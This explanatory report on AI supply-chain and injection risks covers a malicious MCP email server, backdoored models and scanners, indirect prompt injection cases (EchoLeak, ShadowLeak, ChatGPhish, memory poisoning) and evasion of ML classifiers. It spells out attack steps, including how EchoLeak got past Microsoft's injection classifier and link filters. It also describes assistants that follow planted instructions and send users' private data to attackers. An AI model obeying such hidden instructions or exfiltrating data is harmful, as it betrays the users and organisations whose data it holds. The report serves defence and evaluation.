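ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports that the package was downloaded more than 1,643 times before it disappeared from npm, and that the exposed material included password-reset links, invoices and customer data. The download count does not show how many organisations ran the altered version. Koi used download counts to estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have leaked, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found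 Stealing Emails* says the true extent is unknown and may be smaller. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

In this case, the agent asked the tool to send a message to the right customer, and the tool added a hidden recipient. No model output was false, and checking the tool's description or the agent's request would have found nothing wrong. The email logs could have revealed the extra recipient, and Postmark advised affected users to examine them.

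### Malware in a model file

A downloaded model can also contain ordinary malware. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, NCSC-NZ's edition of guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and other agencies, explains that some formats for saving a model can include program code, which runs when a user loads the file. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the model's parameters and reassemble them later.

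In such an attack, the intruder may control the company's machine before the model has answered any questions. The attack does not depend on the model's output, so the model can work perfectly. Some fake tools also cause harm before any agent has used them. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package that impersonates the official MCP server for PostgreSQL databases and sends out details of the computer during installation.

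The guidance recommends file formats that hold only parameters and says they rarely have significant disadvantages. These formats are a good defence against code that runs when a model is loaded, but they offer no protection against a backdoor such as Zhang and Pei's, which is part of the parameters.

### Signatures and inventories

The guidance also recommends hashes and digital signatures for models, but they have the same limit as they do for training data. If an attacker fine-tunes a model to add a backdoor and signs the result, the signature is valid. Signatures are more useful when somebody has tampered with a copy of a reputable company's model, because the altered copy no longer matches the company's signature.

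The fake email tool illustrates both cases. Its developer published under his real name, according to Expert Insights, so a signature in that name would have been genuine. Postmark says it had never published its own MCP server on npm. A company that accepted only packages signed by Postmark would therefore have rejected this one.

The guidance also asks organisations to keep a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and an AI bill of materials, which includes details such as a model's training data and known limitations. The supplier usually writes these documents, and a dishonest supplier can leave out the poisoned training examples. An inventory is more useful after somebody else discovers a problem. A company that had recorded its tools and their versions could have checked in minutes whether it was running postmark-mcp 1.0.16.

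The guidance recommends that organisations keep a registry of specific model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and that they test again before each update. The same rule would suit tools. It would have kept a company on an earlier version of postmark-mcp until somebody reviewed the new one, and comparing the two would have shown the added line. However, security fixes would also have to wait for review.

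### Scanning for a backdoor

A backdoor scanner looks for hidden behaviour in a model without knowing what triggers it. Microsoft's "Trigger in the Haystack" relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It draws text from the model, looks for recurring fragments, and tests which ones change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models.

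However, the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20 per cent. It was also less reliable on backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varied. It found a working trigger in most of the six models with such backdoors.

Its central assumption does not always hold. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 pieces of text sampled from a model with a backdoor was related to the hidden behaviour. A much larger sample might contain more clues but would take longer to produce.

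*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method that looks for backdoor triggers in a model's parameters without running the model. In two small models, the method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method recovered nothing in 16 attempts when Khilar adapted the attack to evade it. The first result is good evidence that the method works against a careless attacker, but a capable one can test a model against any publicly available scanner.

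Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert the attacker's content whenever they perform a certain task, such as writing a short dialogue. Its detection method compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks and selects the three where their predictions differ most. It then looks for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the original's. The paper reports few false alarms in an evaluation covering 216 poisoned models.

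This method works only if the organisation has access to the original model and the poisoned task is on its list. It compares only the wording of answers, and Zhang and Pei's backdoor leaves almost no trace there. To detect that backdoor, a scanner would also have to compare the two models' requests to tools.

False alarms make large-scale scanning harder. The scanner in *TokenScanner* (2026) detected 96.55 per cent of image-generator adapters with backdoors but wrongly flagged 10.95 per cent of clean ones. If one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, scanning 1,000 adapters at those rates would produce about 109 false alarms and probably one correct one. A company that installs two adapters a year can investigate every alarm, but a site that hosts many thousands would need a more precise scanner.

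The guidance itself notes that the effectiveness of such security tools can be hard to verify.

### Testing for an unknown trigger

The guidance advises organisations to test a model before use and periodically afterwards, since unexpected results can indicate poisoning. A general quality test would probably miss Zhang and Pei's backdoor because the models' scores changed so little. A tester can instead ask many questions and record every request the model makes to a tool.

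If each test question has an independent chance q of setting off the backdoor by accident, the chance that n questions all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Zhang and Pei's longest triggers had an accidental rate of about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 general questions would miss the backdoor 37 per cent of the time, and 5,000 would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If the attacker chooses a trigger that general questions never contain, no number of them will reveal the backdoor.

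Questions from the assistant's field make better tests, because the attacker wants the backdoor to activate when the assistant's users ask about their work. The clerk's company could replay a few thousand old invoice queries, with the customers' details swapped for invented ones. This would probably not expose a backdoor triggered by one specific customer or phrase.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered only by several pieces of text spread across a conversation, and others that appear only after someone fine-tunes the model. A company that tests a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on its own invoices needs to test it again.

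Filtering triggers out of users' questions is unreliable. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), triggers made of ordinary words got past nearly every security filter tested. Most of those filters look for commands addressed to the model, but a trigger can be a common word.

When a company tests a model with invented customer records, searching outgoing requests for the invented names may miss a leak, because a model can encode the data before sending it, as Zhang and Pei's does. A more reliable check is to list every server the model tried to contact and investigate any that the company does not recognise.

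## Hidden instructions in emails, web pages and files

A stranger can get an AI assistant to send data to an unfamiliar server without tampering with its model or tools. In indirect prompt injection, the stranger only has to put instructions where the assistant will read them. For example, an email about an unpaid invoice might include a request for other suppliers' account details. An accounts clerk would ignore the request, but the assistant may come across it while answering the clerk's question about something else, and carry it out.

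### Why a model cannot reliably separate reading from obeying

Ordinary software avoids this problem by keeping commands and data apart. When a customer types her name into a web form, a well-written program sends the database a fixed command and sends the name separately. The database then stores the name as text, even if it looks like a command. Programs that paste the two together are open to an attack called SQL injection. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named prompt injection after it because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted material.

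The database remedy has no full equivalent for a language model, which receives the clerk's question and the stranger's email in one stream of text. Developers can insert markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are also input, and their effect depends on the model's training. The software supplies the email for the model to use in its answer, so nothing in the program stops a sentence in the email from influencing that answer.

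The wording of a request doesn't show whether an AI assistant should follow it. "Please send the account statement to the address below" is a proper request from the finance director but a suspicious one from a stranger. The assistant also can't ignore every instruction outside the user's own message, because the user may want it to follow instructions in a document, such as the notes on how to fill in a form. The model therefore has to work out who is making a request and whether that person is entitled to make it, often from the text alone.

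Models don't always obey hidden instructions. In June 2025 Willison said there was a "very good" chance that a model would obey a web page's instruction to email out private data. Some models refused in the tool-poisoning tests by Huang and colleagues five months later. But a model that refuses one wording may obey another, and its response to the same wording can vary.

### Three conditions for theft

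Willison named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data by this route, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an outsider can write
- a way to send something out

Hidden instructions do not increase p in the formula for expected disclosures if the attacker cannot get any content to the model. If the assistant has no private data or no way to send it out, d is zero, however often the model follows such instructions.

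The conditions are easy to meet by accident. An email tool alone meets the first two, because an inbox holds both confidential messages and whatever strangers send. Willison describes a tool server for GitHub that met all three. It could read private code, read public problem reports, which anyone can file, and propose code changes that exposed the private code. An image that loads or a link that the user clicks can also be enough to send data out.

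He lists 14 earlier demonstrations of such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, on products including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They could stop an image from loading much more reliably than they could stop a model from following hidden instructions. A company that connects its own selection of tools cannot count on similar fixes, because no single supplier controls the combination.

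The three conditions apply only to theft. An agent that cannot send data out may still delete files or pay a false invoice on a stranger's instructions.

### EchoLeak, from an email to an outgoing request

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, met all three conditions. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could make it send out an organisation's data by emailing one of its employees. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the data through the system:

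1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. It has no attachment and no malware.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal messages and files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains sensitive details from the internal material.
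4. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image automatically.
5. The request passes through a Microsoft service to the attacker's server, and the details arrive as part of the address.

The employee sees at most what looks like a broken image, and Copilot's answer does not mention the email. The attacker never logs in. Copilot reads the files with the employee's permissions, just as it does when she asks a legitimate question.

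Aim Security's attack got past the protections Microsoft had put at several of these steps: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited which sites could supply images.

Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to follow a link. It works only if the employee asks Copilot something and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email. A single email to someone who rarely uses Copilot might fail, but an attacker could send several on subjects that staff are likely to ask about.

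Microsoft rated the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, 9.3 (critical) on the standard ten-point severity scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). In its higher score, Microsoft treated the damage as extending beyond the flawed component, which seems right for an assistant that can read an employee's mail and files. Neither score measures how likely an attack is.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025 and did so on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. When the flaw became public on 11 June, the company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

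Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use. Given Microsoft's statement, it is better described as a demonstration, and Willison's list includes earlier demonstrations against products already on the market. EchoLeak still deserves its reputation because the attacker needed only someone's email address at any organisation that used Copilot. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

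### ShadowLeak and the company's own monitoring

In EchoLeak, a program on the employee's side sent the request that carried the data, so a company that records its staff's web traffic had some chance of noticing it. However, the request went to a Microsoft address and would have looked ordinary.

In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI had already fixed. Deep Research reads many sources and writes a report, and users could connect it to a Gmail account. If the agent read an attacker's email with hidden instructions, it could collect personal details from other messages and open a web address that contained them.

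Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request left from there and did not pass through the user's computer or the company's network, where a company's monitoring tools usually work. Mail records might show that ChatGPT had read the messages, but the user had authorised that. The company depends on OpenAI to notice or block a strange outgoing request, but it can choose beforehand which mailboxes staff may connect.

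Programming tools can meet the same conditions. Willison reports that the company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page that posed as a guide to connecting two pieces of software contained hidden instructions. Google's Gemini model followed the instructions, collected credentials and code from the programmer's workspace, and sent the data out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site.

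| Case | Private data | Outsider's content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An employee's mail and files | An email | An image that the employee's program loads |
| ShadowLeak | A connected Gmail account | An email | A web address that the agent opens from OpenAI's servers |
| GitHub tool server | Private code | A public problem report | A proposed code change |
| Antigravity | Credentials and code | A web page | A malicious site that a browser agent visits |

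### When the assistant writes the lure

An attacker does not need the assistant's access to private data if they can persuade a person to hand the data over. Ahmeti (2026), a researcher at the security company Permiso, demonstrated this in *ChatGPhish* in May 2026. He added instructions to the description page of a software project on GitHub, then opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's option to have ChatGPT summarise it.

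Хакер's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026) describes an attack in which ChatGPT wrote a normal summary of a web page, followed by a notice that a new device had joined the user's account and a link to check it. The notice looked like a standard OpenAI security warning, but the link led to a domain the attacker controlled. Nothing on the screen showed that the notice and the link had come from the web page.

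Suppose the clerk sees such a notice after asking for a summary of a supplier's page. She follows the link and enters her password, thinking this will protect the account. The fraudster can then try that password on her ChatGPT account, which may contain old conversations about company business and connections to company files.

In a variation, ChatGPT's answer displayed a QR code. A clerk who scans it with her own phone opens the fraudulent page on a device that her employer may not monitor. She also loses the protection of her password manager, which would not have offered to fill in her password on an unfamiliar domain.

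ChatGPT's website also automatically loaded images from the summarised page. Each time it displayed the answer, the attacker's server could learn the user's IP address, some browser details and the exact time. This small amount of data would tell an attacker that somebody at the company had just read the summary.

Ahmeti contrasts the attack with email phishing, which has to get past spam filters, mail gateways and link checks. A web page that the user chooses to open doesn't pass through any of these. The company's web filter can still block the link when the user clicks it, if its blocklist already includes the domain.

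eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself. An attacker has to get text onto a page the target will ask ChatGPT to summarise. Anyone can publish a software project or an article, but altering a page on a supplier's own site is much harder. The clerk also has to follow the link, so *a* in the formula is lower than it was for EchoLeak, where software made the request automatically.

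Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) gives Permiso's account of OpenAI's response. Permiso reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme on 29 April. OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible", marked a revised version "Not Applicable", and finally classed it as a duplicate of another report. According to Хакер, OpenAI did not answer when Ahmeti asked how his finding differed from the earlier one, and had not fixed the problem when he published on 29 May.

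These labels are hard to reconcile. The first suggests that OpenAI's staff could not reproduce the problem. The last suggests that OpenAI already knew of this problem or a similar one, since a duplicate is normally a report of something already on file. Both could be true if the model obeyed the page only some of the time.

Ahmeti argues that the way the answer is displayed is a bigger problem than the model following hidden instructions. The display should be easier to fix, because the model wouldn't have to recognise an attack. The program that shows the answer could block images from a summarised page and label every link that came from it.

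### Instructions that stay in an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation to use in later ones. An instruction that an attacker gets into this memory can influence answers long after the original page or email has disappeared.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already doing this to promote themselves. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In the most aggressive cases, companies tried to put whole passages of advertising into the assistant's memory.

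Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for building the buttons lets anyone with a website use the technique.

The count measures attempts, not how many assistants saved the instruction or how many users received a biased answer. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and its researchers could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in Copilot. But they show a saved memory that listed a demonstration website as a trusted source, so the technique worked at least once.

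A fraudster could use the same route. Suppose the clerk clicks a button on an article about invoicing, and her assistant saves a false billing address for one of her suppliers. The assistant may give her that address weeks later, when she has no reason to connect it with the article. Microsoft found one promotional request that named a domain easily mistaken for a well-known site, which is close to what a fraudster would need. The company also warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust comments that strangers have posted there.

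*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that deleting a malicious email does not delete a memory that came from it. The paper also describes a more elaborate attack, in which someone plants a dormant instruction in memory shared by many agents and a later email activates it. Experiments have shown the stages separately, but the paper's author, Satoshi Matsuoka, found no public record up to 5 August 2026 of an attack that combined them all to cause large-scale damage.

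Users can usually inspect what an assistant has saved and delete entries they don't recognise. Microsoft advises security teams to search emails, chat messages and records of clicked links for web addresses that open an assistant with a request about remembering or trusting a source. This search should find the buttons Microsoft described, but it would miss an instruction inside a document that the assistant reads. A company could turn memory off for staff who handle payments, where the product allows it. Those staff would lose some convenience, but an outsider's instruction could not last beyond a single conversation.

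### Attacks outside the laboratory

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and ChatGPhish were all researchers' demonstrations. Evidence of real attackers comes mainly from searches of the public web.

In March 2026 Unit 42 reported finding hidden instructions on live websites. Some were meant to make an AI system reveal sensitive information, such as a company's contact list. Others were meant to start payments, delete databases or promote a phishing site. One page, which advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount, contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad-review system approve it.

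Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now using a technique that earlier research had treated as mostly theoretical. The evidence shows that attackers are attempting it, but Unit 42 had little information on which attempts worked, so it rated each one by what the attacker was trying to do. It knew of no confirmed case in which a page with hidden instructions had deceived an advertising reviewer in actual use.

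Google ran a broader search in April 2026. It used an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek explains that Google looked for known patterns of injected instructions, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms.

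Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as attributing most of the instructions it found to individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking. The instructions included pranks, helpful guidance for AI agents, and attempts to keep agents away from a site or influence search results. Others were malicious, including commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Only a small number were attempts to steal data.

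This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary browsing, but much less so about a targeted attack on one company. A search for known patterns can miss instructions that don't resemble earlier ones, and the archive contains no private email or internal documents. An attacker who copied EchoLeak would send one email to one employee, and the archive would not include it.

Help Net Security reports that the security company Forcepoint also found real attacks when it searched public websites at about the same time. Both companies counted instructions that an agent might read, so their results don't show what share of agents would obey or how many organisations lost data.

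### What injection detectors can do

An injection detector is a classifier that checks emails, pages or files for instructions aimed at a model, either before or after the model reads them. Detectors are attractive to companies because they can add one without changing the assistant or its permissions.

In EchoLeak, Microsoft's classifier missed the email because it was worded like a business request to a human colleague. A detector has to judge wording, but business email is full of requests, and whether one is an attack depends mostly on who sent it and what the assistant can do. A stricter detector would also block more genuine messages from customers and suppliers.

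Willison objects to products that claim to stop 95 per cent of attacks, calling this "very much a failing grade" in web security. Willison had earlier called even a filter that catches 99 per cent effectively worthless, because an attacker will look for attacks that still work and needs only one.

Some arithmetic shows what he means. If a detector stops each malicious email with probability s, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n emails gets through is

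1 − sⁿ

If a detector stops 95 per cent of emails with hidden instructions, an attacker who sends 14 has a better than even chance of getting at least one through. If it stops 99 per cent, the attacker needs 69 emails, which they can send to a large company in an afternoon.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A detector would probably classify identical emails the same way, which helps the defender. But an attacker with access to the same detector can test wordings in private and send only one that passes. Researchers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to the particular defence.

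Calling detectors "worthless" still seems too strong for an ordinary company. Most of the instructions Google found were crude, and a detector that removes crude attacks lowers p for the many agents that read the open web. Security teams can also learn from its alerts that somebody is attempting an attack. But it would be a mistake to give an assistant access to the ledger, the inbox and the web because of a detector's score.

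Detectors can also check outgoing answers, and Reddy and Gujral recommend stronger filters on these as well as on incoming material. Filtering answers is easier because the filter can look for something specific, such as a link to an unapproved server, without having to infer what an email was meant to do. However, EchoLeak also got past Microsoft's link filter, so an outgoing filter still has to cover every form a link can take.

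### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers also try to make the model less likely to follow instructions from outsiders. The simplest method is to put markers around outside text and tell the model never to act on commands between them. Reddy and Gujral suggest this for emails from external senders. They also argue that a hard separation between outside and inside material could have blocked EchoLeak, but they did not test that claim. Markers alone do not create a hard separation, because the model reads them and the email in the same sequence.

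Developers can also train a model to ignore hidden instructions. In a method OpenAI published in 2024, the developer writes many examples in which a user asks for something and a web page or tool result contains a conflicting instruction. The developer then trains the model to complete the user's request and ignore the conflicting instruction. The method ranks the developer's instructions highest, the user's next, and text from outside lowest. After enough examples, the model should apply the same ranking to pages it has never seen.

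This training addresses the cause more directly than a detector does. The model processes the whole conversation, so it can identify a request for account details as unrelated to the clerk's question. But training only makes the model more likely to ignore such a request. A database that receives a command and a name separately can guarantee that the name won't run as a command, and training can't provide that kind of guarantee. An attacker can also look for wording that the training examples don't cover.

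Ranking instructions by source also fails when the source is misidentified. The buttons that Microsoft found put the company's request into the box where the user types, so the model receives it as the user's own message and ranks it accordingly. Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would save the instruction. To prevent this, the software would have to show the user the request and ask her to confirm it, or refuse to save memories from requests that arrive through a link.

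Summaries raise a similar question about what counts as obedience. A model that reports a fake security notice as part of a web page's contents has not disobeyed its user. In ChatGPhish, the harm came from an answer that presented such a notice as a message about the user's own account.

The surest way to stop a model from following instructions in outside text is to keep that text away from it. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft reportedly added options that exclude external communications from Copilot in some contexts. With such an option on, the clerk could ask about internal records without any risk from a stranger's email, but Copilot could not help her with a question from a new customer. This makes it much less useful to someone whose job is to answer outsiders.

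Developers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In January 2025 Google wrote that it did not expect any single defence to solve the problem entirely, as Willison notes. OpenAI has repeatedly called prompt injection a hard problem for AI products connected to the web and other applications, according to VPN Central's *ChatGPhish Attack Turns Web Pages Into Phishing Payloads Inside ChatGPT Summaries*. It compares the attack to social engineering, in which a fraudster deceives a person instead of breaking into a machine.

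The comparison is useful for a company deciding how far to trust an assistant. Training makes staff harder to deceive, but a sensible employer still limits how much money one clerk can move, in case she is deceived. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a setting called Lockdown Mode and began to label certain ChatGPT functions "Elevated Risk". The labels in effect leave part of the decision to the customer, who has to weigh a function's usefulness to staff against the harm it could do if a stranger's email misdirected it.

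## Manipulated classifiers that admit attackers to a network

A stranger's email usually has to pass a mail filter before a clerk or her AI assistant can read it, and the filter is often a machine-learning model too. Malware detectors make similar decisions about files, intrusion detectors about network traffic, and face verification systems about people trying to log in.

Each of these classifiers takes an input x and calculates a score s(x), such as the estimated probability that an email is malicious. The surrounding software compares the score with a threshold t:

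block x if s(x) ≥ t; otherwise let it through

A mail filter blocks a message if its fraud score is above a threshold t, whereas face verification admits a person if their face matches the stored one closely enough. The organisation or its supplier chooses the threshold. Lowering it in the mail filter stops more fraud but also blocks more genuine invoices.

Software acts on these verdicts automatically, so *a* in the formula for expected disclosures is close to one. The value of *d* varies because a wrong verdict from face verification can open an account at once, whereas a fraudulent email that passes the filter still has to deceive the clerk.

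### Changes that preserve the attack

An adversarial example moves the score across the threshold without changing what the input really is. If x is a malicious program and x′ is the altered version, the attacker needs:

s(x) ≥ t, s(x′) < t, and x′ still does what x did

The last condition makes the problem different from altering a picture. In a typical experiment on an image classifier, a researcher changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Any set of pixel values is still a picture, so the researcher can calculate which changes lower the classifier's score fastest and apply them to all the pixels at once. The same method would break a program file, because changing one byte of an instruction can make the program crash. Changes to an email are also limited, because wording that gets past the filter may no longer persuade the clerk.

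An attacker can change a program more extensively than a picture, where changes have to be small because people will look at it. Hardly anyone looks at a program's bytes, so the attacker can add a great deal of material in places where the computer never runs it. A defence that only guarantees that small changes won't alter the classifier's verdict is therefore of little use for files.

### Catch rates and persistent attackers

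Suppose a company receives 2,000 malicious emails a year, and its filter catches a share c of them. The number that get through is

2,000 × (1 − c)

At a catch rate of 99 per cent, 20 get through. At 50 per cent, 1,000 do.

The difference would barely show in overall accuracy. If the company receives 200,000 emails in total, a filter that catches half the malicious ones and never blocks a genuine one is right 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for letting every email through.

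The catch rate is a better measure, but it is an average over whatever emails attackers happened to send. Suppose 1,960 of the 2,000 emails are crude mass mailings and the other 40 come from someone who has studied the company's filter. If the filter stops all the mass mailings and half of the other 40, it catches 1,980 emails, or 99 per cent, but only 50 per cent of those from the attacker who studied it.

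A persistent attacker also learns from each attempt. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records an exercise in which researchers at Palo Alto Networks built a detector for the web traffic between malware and its operator. They repeatedly queried the detector and adjusted the traffic based on the results until it passed. An email that gets past one company's email filter may also work against every other company using the same filter, until the supplier updates it.

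Test results can be misleading even without an attacker. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. It caught 99.92 per cent of malware while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of harmless programs. Canale then excluded one group of harmless programs, built with Microsoft's development tools, from the training data and tested the detector on them. It gave 18 per cent of them a score above 0.999. With the threshold raised enough to limit false alarms to 1 per cent, the detector caught no malware.

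### Cylance and Proofpoint in 2019

In July 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a general way to bypass Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to judge whether programs were malicious. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) explains that the model relied too heavily on particular strings of text. Adding such strings to the end of a malicious file made the product likely to classify it as harmless. This left the malware's own code unchanged, so it still worked.

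Estimates of the success rate differ. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight reported that the bypass worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center gives a rate of about 85 per cent, while Cylance measured 50 per cent in its own tests. Even the lowest figure is bad for a security product, given how little effort the change took.

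Cylance released a patch within three days. It added checks for tampering, made the model detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still deceive the model by manipulating the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on image recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes deception harder.

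NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* reports that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into email headers, and that anyone who collected enough of them could train a copy of the model. According to MITRE ATLAS, researchers at Silent Break Security discovered the flaw, studied their copy and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the live filter scored favourably. The ATLAS entry gives no success rate.

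As with an injection detector, an attacker who has a copy of the classifier can test different versions of an input in private. The copy does not have to be exact, as long as inputs that fool it often fool the original too.

Researchers carried out both attacks seven years ago, and both products may have changed since. Kaspersky's researchers later found the same weakness in one of their own malware-detection models. In a 2021 exercise recorded in MITRE ATLAS, knowing which features the model used was enough for them to get most of their altered malware past it.

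### False reports that move the boundary

Many mail filters learn from their users. When someone marks a message as spam or moves it out of the spam folder, the supplier may use that label in the next round of training. An attacker who controls some of the reporting accounts can therefore alter the filter.

A very simple spam filter might score a phrase by the share of reported messages containing it that are marked as spam. If users mark 90 of these messages as spam and 10 as legitimate, the score is 90/100, or 0.9. An attacker then sends messages containing the phrase to 90 accounts they control and marks them all as legitimate, which lowers the score to 90/190, or about 0.47. If the filter only blocks phrases that score above 0.5, it now lets this one through. Real filters weigh many features together, but false reports shift their decision boundaries in a similar way.

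False feedback changes the filter itself, so unaltered messages also get through, including those from other fraudsters, whereas an adversarial example gets one altered message past an unchanged filter. The attacker can also report a supplier's genuine emails as spam. If the filter then starts to block real invoices, the company may raise the threshold for everyone or tell staff to ignore the filter's warnings.

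MITRE ATLAS lists a related incident on VirusTotal, where security companies share malware samples. McAfee noticed unusually many reports of one type of ransomware and found that somebody had used a tool to produce many variants of the same file. Some could not run, but VirusTotal's users would still have seen them classified as that ransomware. A detector trained on these variants would learn partly from files that did nothing. The entry does not show that any detector became less accurate, and the false samples were malware rather than spam reported as legitimate.

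### Language models that judge websites

Companies have begun to use general language models for these decisions. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave several models the address, code and screenshot of 19,131 phishing websites and 243 genuine ones. GPT-4.1 identified 93.86 per cent of the phishing sites and Gemini 2.0 Flash 90.47 per cent. Two older detectors, which compare a page with a list of known brands, missed between 57 and 72 per cent of them, whether they used their original lists or expanded ones.

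The models could also answer "uncertain", and a company has to decide what its software does then. The published counts give these results:

| Model | Uncertain sites | Phishing sites missed | Genuine sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Allowed | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Blocked | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Allowed | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Blocked | 2.8% | 10.7% |

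Most offices would not tolerate blocking a quarter of genuine sites. The sample of genuine sites is small and all from recognised brands. Small suppliers' websites might well be blocked more often.

Fraudsters built the phishing sites in 2024 to deceive people and had no particular reason to write for a language model. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a fraudster might alter an email to fool a language model, such as by rewording it, changing its language or adding a misleading story. Its threat model assumes that nothing else verifies the sender's identity. A company can avoid this weakness by keeping its ordinary sender checks when it adds a language model.

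### Language models that judge security alerts

Most alerts that a security team receives from its detectors are harmless, and the team has to decide which to investigate. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how the volume of alerts exhausts analysts and hides real attacks. A language model can screen the alerts first and close those it classifies as harmless. If it closes an alert about a real attack, analysts may never review it, leaving the intruder in the network.

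*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising AI agents to investigate security alerts. The agents judged 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, including 225 related to the attack. They missed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of the attack-related alerts, even though nobody tried to fool them. One cause was that they treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. When their searches returned no records, agents using four of the five methods dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack-related alerts.

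Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors. Using separate agents worked better. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This reduced the share of missed attack alerts to 3.1 per cent.

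The new system sent 18.4 per cent of alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the five methods. Most of the extra work was necessary, because 18 per cent of the alerts were real. Judging by the published scores, only about 12 of the roughly 230 alerts passed to analysts were harmless.

However, two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones in the sample. A one-line program that flagged every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test is good evidence that the five methods are unreliable, since they failed on an easy set. It is weaker evidence of how well the new system would perform where attacks and ordinary work trigger the same rules.

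Canale tested how attackers could influence a language model's verdicts on security alerts. In his simulation of a large technology company, the model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it received but also dismissed 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks. It missed more attacks when attackers put cover stories in fields they could write to. Attackers can also hide instructions in logs, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found that some attacks of this kind got past all four defences tested.

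More training did not reliably help. Canale started with a small model that closed 36 per cent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, raised the figure to between 43 and 86 per cent in six runs. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples instead lowered it to 13 per cent.

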